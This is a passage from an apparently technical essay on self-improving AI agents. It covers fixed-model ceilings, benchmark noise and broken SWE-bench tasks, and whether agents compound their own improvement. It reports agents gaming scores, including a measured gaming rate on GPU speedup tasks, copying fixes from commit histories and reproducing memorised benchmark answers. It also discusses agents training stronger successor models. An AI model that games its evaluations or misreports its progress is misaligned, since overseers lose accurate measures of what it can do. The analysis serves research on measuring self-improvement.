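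It also undercuts part of their criterion, which is that revision levels off unless the set of reachable changes keeps growing. On a scale that ends at 100, gains must shrink even if the set grows forever, so revision can avoid leveling off only on a scale without a maximum.

Task length is one such scale. Suppose the longest task an agent can complete, measured in hours of human work, doubles in every round. If $h$ is that length, one can also convert it into a score out of 100 with the formula $100h/(h+1)$:

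| Round | Longest task (hours) | Gain (hours) | Score out of 100 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 50.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 80.0 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 88.9 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 94.1 | 5.2 |

The agent accelerates in hours and slows down in points, although both columns describe the same progress. The theorem applies only to the points.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs a bounded score. They still expect plateaus on unbounded measures, for three reasons that they argue for but don't prove. An agent will overfit a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors will get harder to fix, and the agent may find ways to game the measure. They point out that gaming would corrupt the measurement rather than limit the agent's ability.

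One could restore the ceiling by assuming that the weights also limit how long a task the agent can ever complete. But that would assume the conclusion, which the second assumption already comes close to doing. If no scaffold the model can construct takes it above $V^*(W)$, then the agent never rises above $V^*(W)$ by rewriting its scaffold. On a scale capped at 100, this assumption is trivially true if $V^*(W)$ is 100. It is informative only if $V^*(W)$ is well below the maximum, and the argument offers no way to estimate $V^*(W)$. Someone deciding whether to keep improving a scaffold needs to know whether the ceiling is one point away or forty. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are unmeasured, and note that Lean can check their algebra but not whether the assumptions fit real agents.

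### Ceilings set by the acceptance rule

An agent can also get stuck well below any limit set by its weights. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a cautious rule for accepting changes to a scaffold. The rule compares a change's gains on tasks the agent had failed with the largest loss it permits on tasks the agent had solved, plus a margin for measurement error.

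Suppose that every task is simply right or wrong, and that the agent fails a share $Z$ of them. A change can then gain at most $Z$. If the rule permits an average change of $\delta$ on the solved tasks, and the error margin is $\varepsilon$, it can accept a change only when

$$Z>(1-Z)\,\delta+\varepsilon.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, this becomes impossible once the agent fails fewer than about 6.7% of tasks. An agent that scores 94% therefore cannot improve further under this rule, however good its proposed changes are. Cai and colleagues show that a second rule can allow further improvement because it measures each change's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted ones. Even with the second rule, confirming an improvement takes more and more test runs as the agent approaches a perfect score.

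In one example, a fixed model wrote 288 changes to a scaffold for data-science programming. In later tests, about a third of the changes seemed to help enough on failed tasks without disturbing the solved ones too much, but the acceptance rule had let through only two. Some of the promising changes it rejected probably looked good by luck. After further runs, however, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that one rejected change raised the score on the test tasks by at least 5.6 points. The agent had found a real improvement, but the 48 validation tasks were too few to provide the evidence the rule required.

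### Why a fixed model might have no ceiling in principle

Results from the theory of computation seem to contradict the idea of a ceiling. A model that can read only a limited amount of text at once cannot carry out every computation by itself, but *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that unlimited external memory removes this restriction without changing the weights.

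Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory through a loop that fetches a prompt from memory, sends it to the model, saves the values from the model's reply, and fetches the next prompt. The model then imitates a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. The machine has 15 states and reads one symbol at a time, either 0 or 1. One state treats both symbols alike, so there are only 29 cases. Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output and checked that it handled all 29 correctly. Longer computations repeat these same steps, so the system can in principle carry out any computation.

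Later work needed even less help from outside the model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, got the same result from Gemini 1.5 Pro without the loop's text processing, by having the model apply 2,027 rules to its own growing output. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, extended the result to untrained models with random weights. They trained only the networks that translated symbols into and out of the model. They argue that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't expand what it can compute. On this view, one can in principle attribute a model's failure at a computable task to the prompt.

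The result for random weights also shows why universality is weak evidence that a model can improve itself. Universality guarantees that a program exists, but the model still has to find it. An untrained model is as universal as the best model, yet it can't write a useful scaffold. An ordinary computer is universal too, and a scaffold can use one to run programs that barely involve the model. For example, a scaffold that contains a chess engine will play excellent chess with any weights. If $V^*(W)$ covered every possible scaffold, it would hardly depend on $W$, which is why the second assumption covers only scaffolds that the model can construct.

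Even "can construct" is vague without a time limit, since unlimited sampling would in theory produce every possible program. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The practical ceiling therefore depends on both the model and how much sampling and testing is allowed.

Errors and the computation needed for each step lower that practical ceiling further. If a model gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, it completes 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps less than once in 20,000 tries. Checking each step helps only if the verifier is good. Schuurmans found that even the tiny set of prompts was brittle. Some models failed, and the one that succeeded could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". The simulation also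 calls a huge model for each step, while an ordinary processor does billions of simple operations per second.

### Agents that can train or call other models

The argument assumes that $W$ contains all the weights the agent uses, which is false if the agent can call another model. SICA, for example, passed many mathematics and science questions to o3-mini. A scaffold that does this can let the agent exceed its own model's ceiling because it adds a second set of weights. The ceiling then depends on all the models and tools together.

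An agent can also use its scaffold to train a model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss SEAL, a 2025 system by Zweiger and colleagues that updates a model's weights using training data the model writes for itself. The fixed-model ceiling doesn't apply to SEAL because $W$ changes, but SEAL gets worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulate.

An agent could also leave its own weights alone and train a separate model to use as a tool. The phrase "any scaffold the model can construct" doesn't exclude this, because training code is also code. With enough data and hardware, the agent could even train a model better than its own and send all its tasks to that model. $V^*(W)$ would then depend on how good a successor the model could build, and therefore on its skill at AI research and its resources.

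Whether a fixed model sets a ceiling depends on whether the agent is allowed to train or call other models. If it isn't, there could be a real limit at any given budget, though nobody has measured it. Fixing one model's weights does little to limit the whole system when the agent can use others.

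## Telling a plateau from noise, small budgets and exhausted benchmarks

Researchers have to infer a fixed model's ceiling from score curves. A curve can flatten well below any ceiling because the run was too short or the benchmark had no usable tasks left. It can also rise when the agent hasn't improved.

### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose an improver makes 80 changes to a scaffold and none of them matters. All 80 agents would solve 20% of the bug reports in a very large collection, but each takes a test with only 60. For a true success rate $p$ and $n$ tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is

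$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{60}}\approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 percentage points. About two thirds of the agents will score between 15% and 25%. But the improver keeps the best one, and the highest of 80 independent scores lies on average about 2.43 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore score about 32.5%. On new bug reports, it will solve 20% again.

The best-so-far score in this imaginary run looks like a learning curve:

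| Agents tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 26.0% |
| 10 | 27.9% |
| 20 | 29.6% |
| 40 | 31.2% |
| 80 | 32.5% |

Nearly half of the rise comes from the first five agents. The curve then flattens, as best-so-far scores do even in a random search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced 80 agents and tested most of them on 60 tasks or fewer, but luck alone can't explain its result. Its best agent scored 50% on 200 tasks, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If all 80 agents had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score only about 27% on the same number of tasks. Luck may still have raised the score a little, because Zhang and colleagues gave the full test only to agents that had done well on the first 60 tasks, and they counted those tasks toward the final score.

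The calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent, but rewrites of one scaffold tend to solve the same tasks, so their scores differ less than independent scores would. This overlap also makes it easier to compare two agents on the same tasks, since only the tasks on which their results differ matter. If those tasks make up a share $q$ of the $n$ tasks, and the difference in scores is $\Delta$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(q-\Delta^2)/n}$. With $q = 0.1$, a three-point gain needs about 440 tasks to be twice its standard error, while many self-improvement experiments use 50 or 60.

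### How much luck adds in real loops

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 questions that the loop had never used. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

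One experiment involved sorting bank customers' questions by topic. The loop's score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the 600 held-out questions fell by 0.6 points. GEPA's validation scores also overstated its gains. With 16 validation questions, they rose by 18.8 points on the banking task, but the real gain was 1.2 points. This doesn't undermine GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

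A lucky score for the current agent can also cause a false plateau. Suppose the current agent has a true success rate of 20% but, by luck, solved 20 of the 60 test tasks. A better agent with a true rate of 26% must solve at least 21 to replace it, and it has only about an 8% chance of doing so. The improver may be producing better agents in every round while the curve stays flat.

Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in", and their evidence for it is mixed. About 14% of late rewrites seemed slightly better than the current version, by up to 1.8 points, but the loops accepted almost none of them. However, in the one setting where the researchers drew new questions every round, the final gain was no larger. Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't improve whole runs either.

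Testing the first and current versions on 64 unused questions reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This test used a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 questions. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains researchers want to detect.

### How long a flat stretch has to be

If each round has the same chance $r$ of bringing an improvement, then $m$ rounds in a row fail with probability $(1-r)^m$. When $r$ is 5%, 20 rounds in a row will fail 36% of the time, so a flat stretch that long is weak evidence that progress has ended. Ruling out a 5% chance with 95% confidence takes 59 failed rounds in a row. Most runs of self-rewriting agents have lasted between 10 and 80 rounds in total.

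By the same formula, the seven failed changes at the end of Kimi K2.7 Code's run in Evo-Bench rule out only a success rate above about 35%. The chance of success may also fall as a run goes on. If it does, a long flat stretch shows that improvements have become rare, but not that none are left.

When Huang and colleagues raised the time limit in Evo-Bench from 24 to 36 hours, GLM-5.2's best-so-far validation score, averaged over each run, rose steeply. It then leveled off between 36 and 48 hours, while Qwen3.7-Max's score rose at a roughly steady rate from 24 to 48 hours. But GLM-5.2's final score on the separate test tasks kept rising, so its apparent plateau on the validation tasks didn't mean more time was useless.

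As with repeated sampling, a steady gain per doubling of the budget looks almost flat late in a run unless the budget axis is logarithmic. But a logarithmic axis can also make luck look like steady progress. In the imaginary run of 80 equal agents, each doubling after the fifth agent adds between 1.4 and 1.9 points by luck alone.

### When the benchmark runs out

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because some tests rejected correct repairs and some answers had appeared in models' training data. Its audit found serious faults in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass these without having seen the answers, the highest score possible without such exposure would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so even a much better agent could have gained less than three points.

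One faulty problem requires a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another case, the description covers one bug in SymPy, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

Leaked answers can raise scores. One Django problem requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced it. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. When prompted to recall the benchmark, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced an original fix or details of a problem description word for word. A rising score can therefore reflect what a model has memorized, and a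 newer model may have memorized more.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. According to its article *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

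The best models scored above about 70% even though about 30% of the tasks are broken, because not every broken task is impossible. Some tests reject good solutions, but others check so little that incomplete ones pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An improver could add a tool that searches those histories, which would raise the score without making the agent better at programming. ELITE's scores of over 80% on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and its slowdown there, are therefore hard to interpret.

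Faulty tasks also mislead an improver that learns from failures. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon study, audited 74 of the tasks that agents failed most often in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and the audit found supported evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. A smaller share of the whole benchmark is probably faulty. But an improver that studies failures works on the tasks that agents fail, and may edit the scaffold to fix faults that the agent doesn't have.

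One easy check is to submit known correct solutions to the scorer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did this with a scorer they had written for SWE-bench Lite bug reports, and it rejected 23 of 50. An agent that reproduced every correct repair would have leveled off at 54% on those tasks. Most of the rejections came from faults in the scorer, such as running all tests with pytest, which Django and SymPy don't use. But this check can't find tests like pylint's, which accept the original repair and reject other correct ones. Finding those requires reading the solutions that failed.

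### Four rounds on 55 bug reports

After repairing the scorer and replacing some of the tasks, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 work on the 55 bug reports mentioned earlier, for up to four rounds each. In later rounds, the model received either no information about its previous attempt, the previous repair, or the previous repair and a list of the tests it still failed. With two models, three kinds of feedback and five repetitions, this came to 1,650 runs. The average gain in the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank for both models:

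| Model | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The researchers point out two confounds. The first is that solved tasks add only zeros to the average gain. In the runs with a list of failed tests, 113 of Sonnet's 275 attempts still had room to improve before round 2, but only 49 did before round 4. For Haiku, the numbers were 194 and 158. If the gains in the table come from the same runs, the gain per unfinished attempt fell from 0.38 to 0.16 for Sonnet and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Haiku, so the zeros explain much of Sonnet's decline but little of Haiku's. The second confound is that the remaining tasks are harder, which could account for the rest.

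Second, each run stopped at the first success, so nobody knows what the agent would have done next. The software filled in the missing rounds with perfect scores. This doesn't affect the gains in the table, but it distorts a simpler measure, the share of rounds that bring an improvement, because filled-in rounds count as failures to improve. Sonnet had about twice as many of these rounds as Haiku because it solved more tasks, so by the final round the stronger model looked worse at revising its work.

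When the models did get another round, they often changed nothing that affected the score. Leaving out the filled-in rounds, this happened in 52% to 59% of Haiku's rounds and 13% to 21% of Sonnet's. At most 2.9% of rounds made the repair worse.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues detected no effect from the kind of feedback, but their experiment had little chance of detecting one. Repetitions of the same task under the same conditions typically differed by 0.096, while the average difference between two of the kinds of feedback was 0.057. They estimate that they would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks for a good chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

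### The same slowdown in people's work

The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. They defined a session as a series of commits (saved sets of changes) that listed an AI as co-author and were less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, commits tended to change fewer lines as the session went on. In the median session, late commits changed about half as many lines as early ones.

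A ceiling set by the model would fit this pattern, but so would ordinary editing, in which a programmer writes the main part first and then polishes it. For comparison, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues analyzed 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, before programmers at the same company used AI tools. They fitted a curve in which each commit is a fixed fraction of the size of the one before. The fraction was 0.86 for the sessions without AI and 0.77 for the AI-assisted sessions, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

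The comparison is loose because the two groups worked on different projects in different years. Changed lines are also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line commit may fix the most important bug. A related measure, the net change in lines divided by all lines added or deleted, was the same for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Measures like these probably can't detect a limit that depends on the model.

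### A test for plateaus

A researcher whose agent has stopped improving can check the other explanations before blaming the model:

1. Repeat the whole run several times. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 mini with the same starting scaffold in two experiments and got 59.4% and 56.9%. That difference is larger than the average gain they found from editing scaffolds with test results. If the agent has a memory, each repetition should also shuffle the tasks, since an order that happens to suit the agent can look like learning.

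2. Test the starting agent and several later ones on a few hundred fresh tasks, and don't use the results to choose between agents. If the score rises on the old tasks but not on the fresh ones, the agent has been lucky or has overfitted. If it still rises on the fresh tasks while the selection score is flat, the plateau is false.

3. Give the starting agent the same budget for repeated attempts. The comparison should include attempts that build on earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues let agents see the test results and try again with the original scaffold, the agents solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 79.0% during five rounds of scaffold editing.

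4. Plot the score against the budget on a logarithmic axis, and if it looks flat, double the budget. Going from 20 rounds to 25 extends the run by only a third of a doubling.

5. Keep running after the first success. With a pass-or-fail score, this can show only whether the agent damages a working solution. To show further improvement, the task needs a score that can keep rising, such as the speed of the program.

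6. Put a stronger model into the final scaffold. If it scores much higher, the benchmark still had room. If it stops at the same level, the tests or the scaffold may be the limit, and someone should read the failed solutions.

For the last check, the study of 55 bug reports ran two models with the same scaffold. Haiku solved 44% to 49% of the tasks and Sonnet solved 85% to 89%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. An exhausted benchmark therefore doesn't explain why Haiku's scores leveled off. But the swap doesn't prove that Haiku had reached its own ceiling, since a better scaffold might have raised its scores too. Testing that requires keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

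### Four scaffolds for one model

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose such an experiment but have not run it. The same model would work on the same tasks with four scaffolds, each of which adds an ability:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would run every round, even after a success, which would remove both confounds of the earlier study. They would record the gain in each round and compare coverage after equal numbers of attempts to see whether a scaffold lets the agent solve more tasks or only solve the same ones sooner.

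They expect coverage to level off with each of the first three scaffolds, but at a higher value when a new tool extends what the agent can do. Only the fourth could raise the plateau during a run, as the agent adds tools. If coverage were the same with all four, their hypothesis that scaffolds extend an agent's reach would be wrong, at least for these tools. The hypothesis would also be weakened if the gains shrank in the same way with every scaffold, as they do in people's sessions, because ordinary editing could then explain the slowdown.

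If the model set a low ceiling, coverage would level off well below 100% even with the fourth scaffold, further doublings of the budget and other improvers wouldn't raise it, and a stronger model in the same scaffold would pass that level. If coverage kept rising as the agent wrote more tools, the ceiling would lie above the highest value reached. Equal coverage with all four scaffolds would be ambiguous, because faulty tests could cause it as easily as the model could.

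The experiment would also need tighter limits on what the agent can do than most agents have. An agent with an ordinary command line can run tests, search code and write scripts. Unless the researchers block these abilities in the simpler scaffolds, every scaffold except the first would give the agent nearly the same tools, and equal coverage would show very little.

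## Whether an improved agent is better at improving itself

An agent can keep improving without accelerating. Its progress accelerates only if each improvement helps it make the next one larger or find it sooner. According to *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2008 for such a loop, in which an AI uses its intelligence to improve the machinery that produces that intelligence. LessWrong's *recursive self improvement* contrasts this loop with a linear succession of improvements and expects exponential growth from it, but does not account for the ceiling on how far the agent can improve.

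### Compounding below a ceiling

Let $x$ be an agent's ability and $C$ its ceiling. The simplest equation that combines compounding with a ceiling is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r\,x\left(1-\frac{x}{C}\right).$$

The factor $x$ makes a more capable agent improve faster, and the bracket shrinks toward zero as the agent nears the ceiling. The constant $r$ sets the overall speed. Differentiating once more gives

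$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=r\left(1-\frac{2x}{C}\right)\frac{dx}{dt},$$

which is positive until $x=C/2$ and negative afterward. Progress therefore speeds up until the agent is halfway to its ceiling and then slows down. With $r=1$, a ceiling of 100 and a starting ability of 5, the numbers are:

| Time | Ability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | – |
| 1 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 51.4 | 23.4 |
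| 4 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 88.7 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 6.8 |

Growth can accelerate early and still level off later, unless the ceiling $C$ rises too. Gains kept growing until time 3, so someone who stopped watching then might have predicted an intelligence explosion. If every improvement raised the ceiling enough to keep $x$ at half of $C$, the equation would become $dx/dt=rx/2$, and growth would stay exponential. A new tool may raise the ceiling of an agent with fixed weights for a while, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the weights impose a final limit.

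Rising scores alone don't show that an agent has become better at improving itself, since a steady supply of easy repairs also makes scores rise. A better test keeps the starting agent, tasks and budget the same and changes only the improver. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* rests on the premise that an agent better at coding is also better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a coding task. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original agent as the improver, the score was 11 points lower, though perhaps partly because fewer of the new agents worked.

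### Strong and weak models as improvers

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues tried an early version of this loop with the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They wrote a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, gets several new versions from a language model and returns the best. Then they gave this improver its own code to improve. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers got better on average at improving other programs, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, they got worse over the rounds. GPT-4 also proposed known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, when rewriting the improver.

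STOP suggests that a more capable model is a much better improver, but Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found little difference in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They separated the skill of writing useful scaffold updates from the skill of using them, which most experiments mix together. To measure the first skill, they had seven models update the scaffolds of the same three solvers on SWE-bench Verified, SkillsBench and MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points.

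No model wrote the best updates for every benchmark. Qwen3-235B's updates brought the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified (8.2 points) and the smallest on MCP-Atlas (0.6). On SkillsBench, the updates of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, added 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's added 2.3. On one task, the solver had failed because it didn't filter for a certain type of event. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and the solver succeeded with either.

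The solvers differed much more in what they gained. For each solver, Lin and colleagues took the largest gain achieved with any of three improvers, so luck probably inflates these numbers a little:

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, starting score | 3.6 | 20.7 | 26.2 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
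| SWE-bench Verified, gain | 4.4 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| MCP-Atlas, starting score | 3.6 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| MCP-Atlas, gain | 1.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| SkillsBench, starting score | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| SkillsBench, gain | 5.8 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, moderately capable models gained the most. The pattern was less clear on SkillsBench, where the weakest model gained as much as the strongest. Strong models may gain less because they already solve many of the tasks, but weak models have plenty of room to improve, so this would not explain their smaller gains on the first two benchmarks.

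On SkillsBench, Lin and colleagues found two reasons why weak models gain little. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. In one case it picked the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, which the software didn't recognize. A scaffold that accepted such requests could fix that. Weak models also stop following skills they have loaded, which is harder to fix from outside the model. A model that judged the logs rated how well Qwen3-32B followed its skills on a scale from 0 to 1, giving it 0.52 just after loading and 0.13 at the end of the task. Opus's rating fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

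These results are evidence against compounding. If replacing a model of nine billion weights with one of the strongest available hardly improves the updates, a somewhat better scaffold around the same model probably won't improve them much either. The factor $x$ would then nearly disappear from the equation. However, the improvers could edit only skills on two of the benchmarks, and skills, prompts and memories on MCP-Atlas, while the tools and control code stayed fixed. In Evo-Bench, where improvers could also write tools, the best and worst improvers finished about ten points apart. Skill at improving scaffolds may matter more when the edits are harder than writing down advice.

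### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine prefer high-scoring agents as parents, which makes sense if such agents also have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, is based on the observation that they don't always. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as addressing a mismatch between benchmark performance and the potential for self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

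Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its five children together solve 90 of 300. Agent B solves 24 of 60, but its five children solve 150 of 300. A has the higher score of its own, at 50% to 40%, but B's clade has the higher pooled success rate, at 48% to 33%. The system draws a random success rate for each clade from a distribution that is wide when there are few test results and narrow when there are many. It then continues from the clade with the highest draw, so a new branch with little evidence still gets a chance. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

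Judging a change by what follows it is an older idea. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, undid self-modifications by backtracking to ensure that reward accelerated over the long term. The clade measure is less demanding, because an agent with good descendants scores well whether or not progress speeds up.

Good descendants don't prove that an agent is a good improver, because its code may just be a convenient starting point for another agent's edits. The practical benefit was also small in the ELITE experiments, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved one more of the 60 tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

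### Letting agents edit the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step outside the agent determines what to change. *Hyperagents* puts the solver and the improver into one program and lets the agent edit both. The model and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

Being able to edit the improver brought no visible advantage on Polyglot. The median score of five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% over 80 rounds on the tasks used in the search, four points short of the original system's result. A difference appeared outside coding, where skill at the task doesn't imply skill at editing code. The agents had to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and design reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, agents with an editable improver scored 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on reward design,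 while those that kept the initial improver scored 0.0 and 0.213. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly worse than the agents with an editable improver.

The starting agent scored 0.0 on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early gain came from learning the right format.

A transfer test comes closer to measuring compounding. The researchers took agents from the runs on papers and robots and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then kept the improver fixed for 50 rounds and measured

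$$\text{imp@}50 = s(A_{\text{best}})-s(A),$$

where $s(A)$ is the test score of the starting solver and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the new solver with the best validation score. By transferring the improver and the solver separately, they could see which one carried the benefit:

| Improver | Starting solver | Median gain in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.000 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.100 |
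| Transferred | Initial | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. Improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the same task. This is good evidence that an agent with a fixed model can become better at improving agents, and that the skill carries over to a new kind of task. Judging by the logs, the agents may have become better by writing themselves a program that tracked scores across rounds and a memory for their conclusions. In one entry, an agent noted that an earlier version judged papers accurately but rejected too many, while another was more balanced, and it planned to combine them.

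But the initial improver was a very weak baseline. The starting solver again scored zero because of its answer format, and the initial improver usually couldn't fix this in 50 rounds. In a longer experiment, the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds. The search reached 0.640 from the transferred agents and 0.610 from the initial agent, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the other experiment, the transferred improvers had reached 0.630 in 50 rounds without changing. The better improver seems to have raised the speed, $r$, in the equation, but there is little sign that it raised $C$.

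Even when it started from a good grading program designed by people, the method raised the program's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. *Hyperagents* presents self-accelerating improvement as a long-term motivation but states that these results don't establish it.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

The company Weco tested compounding more directly with AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent. The agent improves other programs, such as code for training a model or solving a scheduling problem, within a fixed dollar budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run without human intervention. AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and kept a rewrite only if it beat the best agent so far on data that the agent couldn't see.

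Seven accepted rewrites raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. That production agent also did all the rewriting, running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next edit, but the agent making the edits never changed. The run therefore shows that improvements can accumulate, but it did not test whether an improved agent is better at improving itself.

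The accepted rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not come faster as the run went on. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, for an average of 4.3 across the three runs. If all 100 agents in a run had been equally good and their grades had differed only by luck, an average of 4.2 agents after the first would still have set a new record. The number of accepted rewrites alone is therefore not evidence of progress.

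The tests on unseen tasks are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tried the starting agent, the agent from step 47 and the final agent on four other benchmarks. Three had new tasks of familiar kinds, and the fourth, weather forecasting, was unlike anything in the search. Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four, and the final agent matched or beat the production agent. But the agent from step 47, two rewrites before the final one, did better than the final agent on two of the four, including weather forecasting.

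The agents also gamed their scores less often in a separate test, where they wrote code for graphics processors and saw how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers then checked whether the speedup survived in real training programs. They counted 32% of 38 cases as gaming, down from 55%. The production agent's rate was 39%, or about three more cases.

Several of the rewrites addressed familiar problems. The starting agent always built on its best solution and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent alternates between five strategies, and after every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. With a fixed budget in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts, but an agent can hardly make its prompts 50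 times shorter a second time. At least one addition, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent chose.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, which compared the rewritten agent from step 47 with the production agent as improvers. Both started from the same code, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 with the rewritten agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent. The rewritten agent got near its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

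The similar final grades don't rule out compounding. Both improvers may have come close to the same limit on these tasks, in which case a better improver could only have reached it sooner. The production agent was also already a strong improver, which made it hard to beat. The test didn't include the original starting agent as an improver, so it can't show whether the seven-rewrite search had made that agent's descendants better at improving agents.

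Weco had already announced AIDE² in July 2026, along with a scale of four levels. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), describes them:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the loop, but people improve the agent faster |
| 1 | Self-improvement is more cost-effective than human research and development |
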